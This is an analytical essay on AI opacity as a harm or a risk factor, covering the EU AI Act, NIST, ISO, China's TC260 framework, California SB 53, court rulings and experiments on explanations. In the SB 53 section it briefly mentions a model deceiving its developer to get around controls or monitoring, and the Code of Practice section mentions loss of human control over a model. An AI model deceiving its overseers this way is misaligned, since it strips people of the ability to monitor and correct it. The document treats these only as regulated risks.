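Another change in the Omnibus illustrates the difference between a control and a right. For AI built into certain regulated products, the Commission may limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent protection. This makes sense for documents, logs and oversight, because one safeguard can replace another. The power does not cover Article 50 or Article 86.

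### What applies in December 2026

Articles 11 to 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. It says it did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output.

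The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But Article 86 refers to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes a listed system high-risk was postponed. It is therefore unclear whether someone refused a loan this winter could use the right to an explanation. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The Act counts deployers as operators, so on a literal reading, a bank that keeps renting an older, unchanged credit model might never owe an applicant an explanation under the Act.

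### Systemic risks and their sources

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had separate rules since August 2025. According to the European Commission's text, the Act uses the term "systemic risk" only for risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate these risks, "including their sources".

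The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, lists a lack of explainability or transparency as a source of systemic risk, separately from the risks themselves. Its safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The sources are a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up), and a mixed group that includes the lack of explainability or transparency, access to tools, how a company releases the model and how many people use it.

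That placement fits the Act's definition because opacity is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The bank's modest credit model is opaque too. A company must still address opacity, because its duty to assess and mitigate risks extends to their sources.

The safety measures mentioned in the Code also include gaining insight into a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The Code's "Transparency" chapter has a form for companies to document a model for the AI Office and for businesses that build on it. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, signing the Code gives a company no legal presumption that it complies with the Act. An error in the Code's classification would therefore not bind a court.

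### A property, an objective and a source

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, in January 2023. The framework describes a good system as a standard for judging how far real ones fall short. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems, including "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". For NIST, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user.

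A system can fall short on a characteristic to varying degrees, and NIST accepts that organisations may have to trade one characteristic against another, such as interpretability against privacy. A bank could follow the framework conscientiously and still settle for a fairly opaque model. NIST adds that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

The framework also discusses opacity when explaining why AI risks are hard to measure. NIST writes that "inscrutable AI systems can complicate risk measurement", and attributes this inscrutability to limited explainability, poor documentation and uncertainties inherent in AI. Here, as in the loan case, opacity leaves the size of a risk unknown, and may or may not make the risk bigger.

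NIST's supplement on generative AI, AI 600-1, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks, none of them called opacity. The closest is "Value Chain and Component Integration", which covers third-party components, such as datasets, that a company builds into its product but can't trace to their source.

Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, lists "lack of transparency and explainability" as a risk source, alongside the complexity of the environment and the level of automation. Annex A also includes transparency and explainability among the objectives an organisation might pursue. Because ISO defines risk in terms of objectives, opacity can be both a source of risk and a failure to meet an objective. An opaque model may cause a bank to miss its objective of treating applicants fairly, and it also fails to meet the objective of transparency. ISO/IEC 42001, the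 related standard for management systems, has similar lists of objectives and risk sources, and its controls include technical documentation, event logs and information for users.

Neither list of risk sources in the ISO standards is mandatory. The lists are prompts to help an organisation work out its own risks, so their entries can overlap more than legal definitions can.

Leone de Castris, comparing these standards with the NIST and Chinese frameworks, made a table with separate columns for risk sources and hazards. The sources include lack of transparency and lack of explainability, at the level of the algorithm and model. The corresponding hazards include discriminatory outputs, "lack of accountability" and "lack of full control over the model". The last two are missing safeguards, so the table lists some causes as effects, although it was designed to separate them.

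### Built into the technology

The AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the Chinese standards committee, is also guidance. Its first version, from September 2024, separates safety risks inherent in AI from those that arise when people apply it. It places explainability in the inherent group, under models and algorithms. Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds a group for the wider effects of AI's use.

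*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) notes that the framework "organizes by risk source rather than domain of harm". The taxonomy, written for the auditing company Eticas, lists "Transparency and Explainability" as one of ten top-level categories, alongside "Bias and Fairness". An auditor using both the framework and the taxonomy would therefore find the same problem at different levels.

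Calling opacity inherent suggests that engineers should address it, and the 2024 framework does recommend research to make AI more explainable. The term fits opacity caused by a model's complexity, but it fits secrecy poorly, because a company that withholds its documentation could publish it.

### Publish and report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, starts with the problem of developers keeping information secret. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of the largest models, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it on their websites. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments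 of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

California's law addresses the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but a developer can violate it without causing such an incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish required documents, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or ignores its own framework. Companies may still redact trade secrets from what they publish.

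California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents in the definition involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This can be reportable before anyone is hurt, and it is a form of opacity that none of Burrell's three kinds quite covers.

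| Provision | Operative words | Role of transparency or opacity | Does a breach need proof of harm? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 11–13 | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Control | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | "to prevent or minimise the risks" | Control that opacity can disable | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
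| AI Act, Article 50 | "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" | Duty to the public, mainly a control on deception | No | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Right | No, but the person must consider the impact adverse | Not postponed, but its effect before December 2027 is unclear |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Risks and their "sources" | Opacity is a risk source; transparency is also a safety measure and a commitment | Voluntary | In use |
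| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | "accountable and transparent" | Property of a trustworthy system | Voluntary | In use |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | "lack of transparency and explainability" | Opacity is a risk source; transparency is also an objective | Guidance | In use |
| TC260 framework | "unpredictable and untraceable outputs" | Opacity is a risk inherent in the technology | Guidance | Version 2.0 |
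| California SB 53 | "clearly and conspicuously publish" | Duty to publish and report | No | In effect since January 2026 |

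## Is opacity a harm in itself?

The standards treat opacity as a source of risk, and the laws mostly penalize companies for failing to disclose information. Neither approach shows whether opacity alone harms people. Suppose instead that the model in the loan case used accurate data on the applicant's income, used neither her race nor any proxy for it, and correctly predicted that she would fall behind on the payments. If the bank still cannot tell her why it refused her, has she lost anything?

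Whether opacity is a harm in itself depends on whether it can leave someone worse off even when the system works perfectly. If it can't, the trouble with opacity is the mistakes it hides, and it belongs among the causes of harm. If it can, opacity belongs on a list of harms in its own right, because the person's loss doesn't depend on an error. That wouldn't prove that ignorance is bad for its own sake, since what she loses might be something else, such as the chance to plan.

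### What Josef K. could not do

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts *The Right to Explanation* (2022) with Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's novel *The Trial* without ever learning the charge. She compares him to a group of teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after a complex, proprietary model scored their work, and who could find nobody to explain the scores.

Vredenburgh borrows her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what a decision-maker may do, and the limit is justified if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear. She then argues that a right to explanation meets these conditions.

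She calls this interest informed self-advocacy. It consists of people's abilities to tell rule-makers what they need and value (representation), to find out what the rules reward and act accordingly (agency), and to get mistakes and unfairness put right (accountability). These abilities matter most in institutions that hold power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and, in many societies, lenders. She argues that such an institution is neither legitimate nor fair if the people under it cannot follow its rules or challenge its errors. Opacity threatens people's ability to do both, whether it comes from an algorithm or a traditional bureaucracy.

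Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need an explanation, and not merely some evidence that something went wrong. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles it. Most people don't have such help, and they can learn little from a bare fact such as a red score unless they also know why the employer thought it relevant.

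Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. One states the rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people object. The other sets out what people generally have to do to get the result they want, which helps them plan.

She acknowledges that a simple explanation may be too crude to use, a detailed one may be unreadable, and one written for each person would be very expensive. She therefore proposes a general description of the rules, together with free experts who can help people apply it, as caseworkers do in welfare systems. A general description can be enough for people to dispute a decision. For example, an Australian welfare algorithm wrongly calculated that seasonal workers had been overpaid, because it assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could dispute their debts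 without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own files.

If the decision was correct, opacity affects the three abilities differently. The applicant loses least in accountability, because there was no mistake to correct and she has missed only the chance to find that out. She loses more agency, because she still wants a van and doesn't know whether to pay off a credit card, wait a year or give up. She also loses representation, because a refusal can be correct under the bank's rules even if the rules are bad, for instance if they penalise anyone with an irregular income, and she cannot object to a rule she has never seen. Josef K. would have much the same complaint if he had been guilty, because he never had the chance to obey the law.

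However, Vredenburgh asks for less than her title suggests. The explanations meant to help people plan are generalisations, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay, and she says they do not describe how a particular decision was made. For the reasons behind a decision, she accepts simple rules that roughly match what a complex model does. A bank could therefore give an applicant most of the explanation she is owed without making its model any easier to understand. Vredenburgh would prohibit an opaque procedure outright only where the stakes are high, the procedure distributes harms or entitlements, and people have no opportunity to learn how to conform to its rules. Because she is arguing for a right, she needs to show only that people would have a reasonable complaint in a world without explanations, not that each unexplained decision harms somebody.

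### When knowing would change nothing

People use information to plan and to object, but Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that people can have a claim to information even when they can do nothing with it.

One of their cases is Carmen Arroyo, who wanted to bring her son Mikhail home after an accident had left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her apartment complex screened him with a product called CrimSAFE. According to the report, he had a disqualifying criminal record, but no details were given, even to the manager, who turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. By the time his mother found out what the report was based on, it was too late to do anything useful.

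Rubel and colleagues see a serious material harm in Arroyo's case and a separate "informational wrong", which is that she could not make sense of what had happened to her family. They call the ability to understand and judge the important parts of one's own life cognitive agency. To defend its importance, they use the philosopher Thomas Hill's point that a kind lie can wrong the listener even if it changes nothing she does, because it stops her from understanding her own situation. They argue that withholding important information can do the same.

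Mikhail's case doesn't fit the test exactly, because the report on him was wrong, but the principle behind it does. Rubel and colleagues require only that a system affects something significant in a person's life, not that it makes an error or even produces a bad result, so the applicant whose loan the model approves has a claim too. They add that other interests can outweigh such a claim, and that satisfying it need not take much. For a background check, it might be enough to tell people that an algorithm produced the score, what its important limitations are and which factors weighed most.

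Their argument is the only one here that treats ignorance as bad regardless of what the person might have done with the knowledge. It is also the easiest to doubt. Someone who lies gives another person a false belief, while a bank that stays silent leaves her without information that many people are content not to have. Arroyo's case moves us partly because she wanted to know, and a borrower who has never wondered about his credit score seems to have lost very little.

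Arguments from dignity rest more on how an institution treats people than on what they understand. Buijsman (2026) collects several in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Chan holds that doctors can respect a patient's dignity and autonomy only if they can explain the diagnosis or treatment they recommend. Meyerson and Mackenzie say that a court should hear defendants even when it doesn't need their evidence to reach the right verdict. Lazar makes the political argument that those who hold power over people must answer to them even if they use that power well. Buijsman agrees with them that it matters whether people could steer their own outcomes "even if the outcomes were exactly the same".

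Buijsman also explains why people need the reasons for a decision, as well as the data behind it, to contest it. The applicant may agree with every fact in her file and still think that the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them. If the conclusion was right, she has missed a hearing that she would have lost. Whether people think such a hearing is worth having depends on whether they value fair procedure for itself or only for its results, and the thought experiment cannot settle that disagreement.

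### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019.

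CK gained nothing from the victory. The agency had told her only her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". That information suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with a finding that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The agency sent her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

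CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

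The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The Vienna court might find it enough for the agency to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. In the loan case, the lender could explain by letter that the same application would have cleared the cut-off with two more years of trading accounts. The CJEU also ruled that complexity does not excuse giving no explanation.

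The judges ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of scores might well have contained. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

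Whether or not CK suffered a harm, an Austrian ruling in 2019 established that her right had been breached, and the CJEU only interpreted the law behind it. The CJEU's reasoning doesn't depend on whether CK could have paid €10 a month, so the agency would have breached her right even if its assessment had been accurate. But the judges gave the right a practical purpose, mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. They mention compensation as a separate right that access to information helps people exercise, and the GDPR grants compensation only to people who have suffered damage. Unlike Article 86 of the AI Act, the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't require the person to consider the decision harmful, though it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

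### Can someone sue for not knowing?

American federal courts have had to answer the question about harm more directly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* explains that plaintiffs must prove a real and individual harm even when a federal law expressly lets them sue. Lawyers call this requirement standing. When the harm is a lack of information, they call it an informational injury.

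In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted to see the campaign-related finances of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation. The Federal Election Commission had decided that AIPAC was not the kind of body that had to publish them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the voters could sue because being unable to obtain the information was a genuine injury, "directly related to voting, the most basic of political rights". The injury counted even though every other voter lacked the same information.

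*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2021), Sergio Ramirez was trying to buy a car, but the dealership wouldn't sell to him because an alert on his credit report showed that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. He sued the credit reporting company TransUnion on behalf of a large group. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that every member who wanted damages had to show a concrete harm, since "an injury in law is not an injury in fact".

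Part of the claim concerned information that TransUnion had sent to the group in the wrong format. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) gives three reasons why the court found no informational injury. The plaintiffs had still received the information. Unlike the law in *Akins*, the law in this case did not entitle the whole public to information. And the plaintiffs could not point to any consequence of the wrong format, such as trouble correcting an error.

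Lower courts have since followed both decisions. The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, considered undisclosed contributions to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and found that the plaintiffs' inability to obtain the figures was a "quintessential informational injury". In *Kelly v. RealPage*, decided the same year, another appeals court set a stricter test for consumers. According to the law firm Rieders Travis, which quotes the test, they must show that they did not receive legally required information, that the omission caused them "adverse effects", and that those effects bear on the interest Congress meant to protect. The plaintiffs, who had been the subjects of tenant-screening reports, met the test. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that RealPage had not disclosed where it got its information and that the court accepted this had affected them adversely.

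Missing information can therefore be enough of an injury for a voter, while a consumer has to show that it led to something further. That is close to the test of the correct decision, and the applicant with the sound refusal would have a borderline case. US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for turning someone down. If her lender gave none, she could say that she was unable to check her file or prepare a better application, but it isn't clear that a federal court would accept the complaint about a better application on its own. The applicant who got his loan could not show either harm.

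Standing rules determine who may sue in federal court, but they are an imperfect guide to who has been harmed. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique of *TransUnion* in the *Boston University Law Review*, argues that the Supreme Court has made private lawsuits largely ineffective for enforcing privacy laws. State courts are often less restrictive, so the same missing information may support a case in state court but not in federal court.

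### If the answer is right, why explain it?

The most common objection is that explanations are only a means to better decisions. Buijsman describes several philosophers who take this view. London argues that choosing a more explainable but less accurate medical system can leave diseases undiagnosed. Krishnan points out that statistics on outcomes can reveal discrimination without anyone looking inside a model. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that a right to explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way of getting what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but find such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

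Buijsman replies partly on the critics' own terms, citing experiments in which people working with accurate but opaque systems made poor decisions. These experiments give a reason to treat opacity as a risk factor, but they don't show that a correctly refused loan applicant has lost anything. Her best reply is that an accurate refusal doesn't help her plan what to do next. But a published lending guide or a competent adviser might, in which case an explanation of her particular score is only one way to provide the guidance she is missing.

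Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) raise a different difficulty for self-advocacy. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and someone can check it. In many decisions, people can't state the right criteria beforehand and have to discover them as they go. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring true, checkable explanations makes these decisions worse. A bank that could use only the factors it can state and defend might turn away more people who would have repaid. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness and trust sometimes can. This is a good argument against a blanket right, but a weaker argument that nothing is lost, because a person denied an explanation still loses something even when the denial is justified.

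### People cannot explain themselves either

Human decisions can be opaque too. Loan officers relied on hunches before banks had models, and doctors prescribe some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work. London asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people do. Karlan and Kugelberg find no justification for holding automated decisions to a higher standard than comparable decisions elsewhere in public policy.

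Vredenburgh agrees that bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms, and applies her right to both. She adds that explanations may be easier to produce for an algorithm, since engineers can probe it with new cases or build a simpler copy. Others argue that human and algorithmic opacity differ. Rubel and colleagues suggest that people have a sense of how human decision-makers can be arbitrary, but no similar sense for software. Buijsman notes that a human explanation, even a poor one, gives other people something to judge.

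The objection refutes the view that opacity is a fault peculiar to AI, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. An applicant refused on a loan officer's unspoken hunch is just as stuck as one refused by an opaque model. The medical comparison is also inexact, because the refused applicant doesn't know the reasons of an institution that has power over her, whereas a patient who doesn't know how a drug works is missing a piece of biology. The bank also chose its model, while a drug may be unexplained because nobody knows how it works.

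### Wrongs without damage, and secrets worth keeping

Someone who enters a stranger's house without permission, sits there for an hour and leaves everything as it was has violated the owner's rights without making the owner worse off. *TransUnion* relies on a distinction of this kind, and CK's case is compatible with it. Perhaps the correct but unexplained refusal also violates a person's rights without making them worse off. Rubel and colleagues seem to think so, since they chose the word "wrong" and kept "harm" for the lost job or home.

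How much this matters depends on the definition of harm. The applicant's complaint falls outside Guide 51's narrow definition but inside the Society for Risk Analysis's broad one. Still, the planning problem is more than a technical violation because the applicant, unlike the owner of the armchair, may waste months on the wrong remedy.

Some secrecy also protects people. If a bank revealed exactly which signals it uses to detect fraud, fraudsters would avoid them. Fully disclosing how it scored one customer could expose other customers' finances. To address the worry that applicants will game the rules, Vredenburgh suggests telling them what makes people repay instead of which stand-ins the model measures. An applicant who acts on that advice becomes a better borrower, so the bank has little reason to object. When information has to stay confidential, the CJEU's procedure at least allows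 a judge to see it. The person may still lose something by not seeing it herself, but somebody independent has decided that the loss is justified.

### Who loses something

The arguments that opacity is a harm in itself are strongest when a powerful institution denies someone something important and keeps its criteria secret. Even if the decision is correct, the person cannot plan or object to the rule. Technical illiteracy can have the same effect, because a formula the person cannot understand is no more useful to them than no explanation.

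Complexity is a weaker reason to call opacity a harm in itself. If the bank can truthfully say what would have changed the result, the applicant loses little when no engineer can trace how the model turned several hundred facts into one score. The applicant does lose something important when the model is so complex that any simple account of it would be false.

The approved applicant loses at most some understanding of his own affairs, and that is a loss only if understanding matters apart from its uses. Citizens have a stronger claim to have been harmed, at least in American law, when the missing information bears on how they vote. The loan officer and the regulator lose nothing themselves, and the regulator's ignorance hurts people only because decisions are often wrong.

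## Is opacity a risk factor?

Calling opacity a risk factor means that the same bad data, bias or careless use does more harm when a model is opaque than when it is readable. People may not notice the errors, or they may trust the model too much or too little. Those it harms may also be unable to prove their case, which leaves them without compensation and gives the organization using the model little reason to change. Researchers have studied detection and trust in experiments, but the argument about proof is based on individual cases and logic.

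### Errors that nobody catches

More transparency would help correct errors only if the information revealed them and someone who examined it could recognise them and had the power to act. An analyst at the bank who could read the credit model might see that it lowers applicants' scores for irregular income. She would still need to know that this is misleading for a parcel courier, and the bank would have to let her overrule the score.

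*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated what flats in New York had sold for, with help from a simple pricing formula. Some saw the formula, including the dollars it added for each feature of a flat, and others saw only the price it predicted. Nearly all the predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

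The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the formula predicted far too high a price. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. The effect was small. Converting the published test statistic suggests that seeing the formula accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in how far people departed from the prediction. But the effect was the opposite of what most people would expect, and it appeared again with 750 new participants.

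People who saw a formula with only two features did get better at predicting its output, so understanding a model and noticing its mistakes are apparently different skills. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage for participants who also saw a note pointing out the flats with unusual layouts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload caused the disadvantage. Their participants were ordinary people paid a couple of dollars, and an engineer with a week to look for faults might do much better.

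Later studies have mostly tested whether people decide better with an AI's answer and an explanation than with the answer alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments in which people chose among fixed answers. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). People given AI support with explanations outperformed people given no support by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer. When Haag left out experiments with a high risk of bias, the gain from explanations fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

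Explanations of how different data would have changed the result, which the CJEU thought might be enough for CK, made no measurable difference to performance in this analysis (−0.02). They could still help an applicant plan, but these experiments measured the decision-maker's accuracy.

Results for doctors are similar. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a clearer gain among 76 dermatologists, whose accuracy rose from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of them got worse.

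An explanation also has to be correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people studied an AI's classifications and then tried to predict its decisions from the explanations alone. They did worse when the explanations were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, and a further drop to 55% made no difference. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. Both papers could be right if the approximation is close enough, but a doctor using an opaque system can't easily check how close it is.

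All this evidence comes from a small part of the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 that had tested their claims on people.

### Too much trust, or too little

To reduce harm from misplaced trust, transparency would have to make people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. Making people more trusting in general could help or do damage at a bank, depending on how good its model is. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but we can't tell from this whether the systems deserved that trust.

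Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, studied when and how often doctors follow AI advice. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. One group got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a second got a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a third got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

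Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who got the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list also gave radiologists more information than the plain diagnosis, but those who saw it were much more likely to follow wrong advice. When the list's first suggestion was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases with a plain diagnosis and in about 30% with reasoning.

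The benefit of showing radiologists the reasoning is less certain than the headline figure suggests, because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step (80% of cases against 75%). An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant gain on cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every group, though they point out that this excludes cases where the advice could have made more difference. The experiment also left GPT-4's inner workings as opaque as before. The radiologists had a text they could compare with their own knowledge, which is useful even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

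*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found and coded. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and by more when the AI gave an explanation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The result for explanations is exploratory, and systems that give explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

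Part of the trouble may be that participants seldom find out whether they were right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team. Where people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. Where people saw explanations and did learn the answers, the pair did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes no effect. Only ten of the studies gave such feedback, and none assigned it at random. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who never learns the correct answer can't tell a good explanation from one that is only persuasive.

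People may also need less information about a system than these experiments gave them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave 110 participants advice from AIs that expressed more or less confidence in each answer. In four of the five groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, and only the match between its confidence and its correctness varied. Participants reached 67% accuracy where the match was worst and 78% where it was best. A fifth group also reached 78%, with an AI that was right only 55% of the time. The groups had just over 20 people each, so the exact figures may not replicate. But nobody needed to know how the AI worked, as long as its confidence indicated when its advice was likely to be right.

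### Proving what happened

Opacity can also make matters worse after the harm has occurred. Carmen Arroyo learned what was in her son's screening report too late to use it. People who cannot show why a system rejected them may go without compensation, which makes their loss more severe. A company that expects no claims also has less reason to fix its model, so further losses become more likely.

Transparency would help here only if the information reached the harmed person or someone acting for them, connected a fault in the system to the loss, and concerned something the law forbids. The person would also need the money and time to use it. A letter telling the loan applicant that her employment history is too short meets few of these conditions if the real problem is her postcode.

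It is also difficult to get information to the people an AI system harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. A notice or explanation written for users would probably never reach these people. Li and colleagues add that people harmed in this way often depend on slow, indirect remedies, such as writers' lawsuits against AI companies for using their books. It is hard to measure how many valid claims fail for lack of information, because people who never find out that a system harmed them don't make claims.

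### Three incidents out of 499

Li and colleagues recorded what went wrong in each incident separately from the resulting harm, so opacity could appear as a cause without also counting as a harm. They took their cases from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, another public collection. Two researchers assigned each incident up to two harms and as many failures as applied. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* similarly has one scheme for harms and another for the technical and procedural causes of an incident.

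They recorded a lack of transparency about a model's capabilities or limitations in three incidents, or 0.6%. Another 80 (16%) involved "undisclosed or unwelcome use", where somebody used AI when others expected human skill, work or creativity. This category includes both concealed uses, such as students cheating with AI, and uses people simply disliked, such as an AI-generated picture that angered artists when it won first prize at a state fair. The total doesn't, therefore, show how often missing disclosure was the problem. The most common failure was malicious use, in 198 incidents, many of them deepfakes. A better understanding of the model would probably have done little to stop the people who made the deepfakes.

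Li and colleagues coded the problem that contributed most directly to the harm, and a risk factor usually contributes less directly, so opacity may contribute to more than 0.6% of harm. Their discussion of improper use includes a Canadian lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. She said she hadn't realised it could do that, so by her account she also didn't know a basic fact about the system's limits.

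The reports also have gaps. Li and colleagues warn that the databases record single events and miss damage that builds up slowly, that sensational stories get more coverage, and that companies have little incentive to publish the problems they find during development. The reports also cannot establish that a failure caused a harm. It follows logically, though not from their data, that the errors opacity hides best are the least likely to be recorded, because an incident enters a database only after somebody notices it. The study covers only generative AI, so it leaves out credit models, where a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one.

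### Can testing replace understanding?

Alex London, who objects to trading accuracy for explanations in medicine, argues that we can judge a system by its results. Medicine has long judged drugs such as aspirin this way. By contrast, surgeons relied on a plausible explanation when they performed radical mastectomies. They thought that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that this was false. London would restrict each AI system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, compare it with existing practice in trials, and keep checking it after it enters use.

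A position called computational reliabilism gives this argument a philosophical basis. *Grounds for trust* (2019) developed it for computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies it to algorithms. On this view, we are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the process behind them is reliable, and the evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, such as from testing methods, performance measures and its developers' competence. *Beyond transparency* gives the example of an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals. Looking inside it could seem to justify a belief about a particular suspect, even though the outside evidence would show that the algorithm is unreliable.

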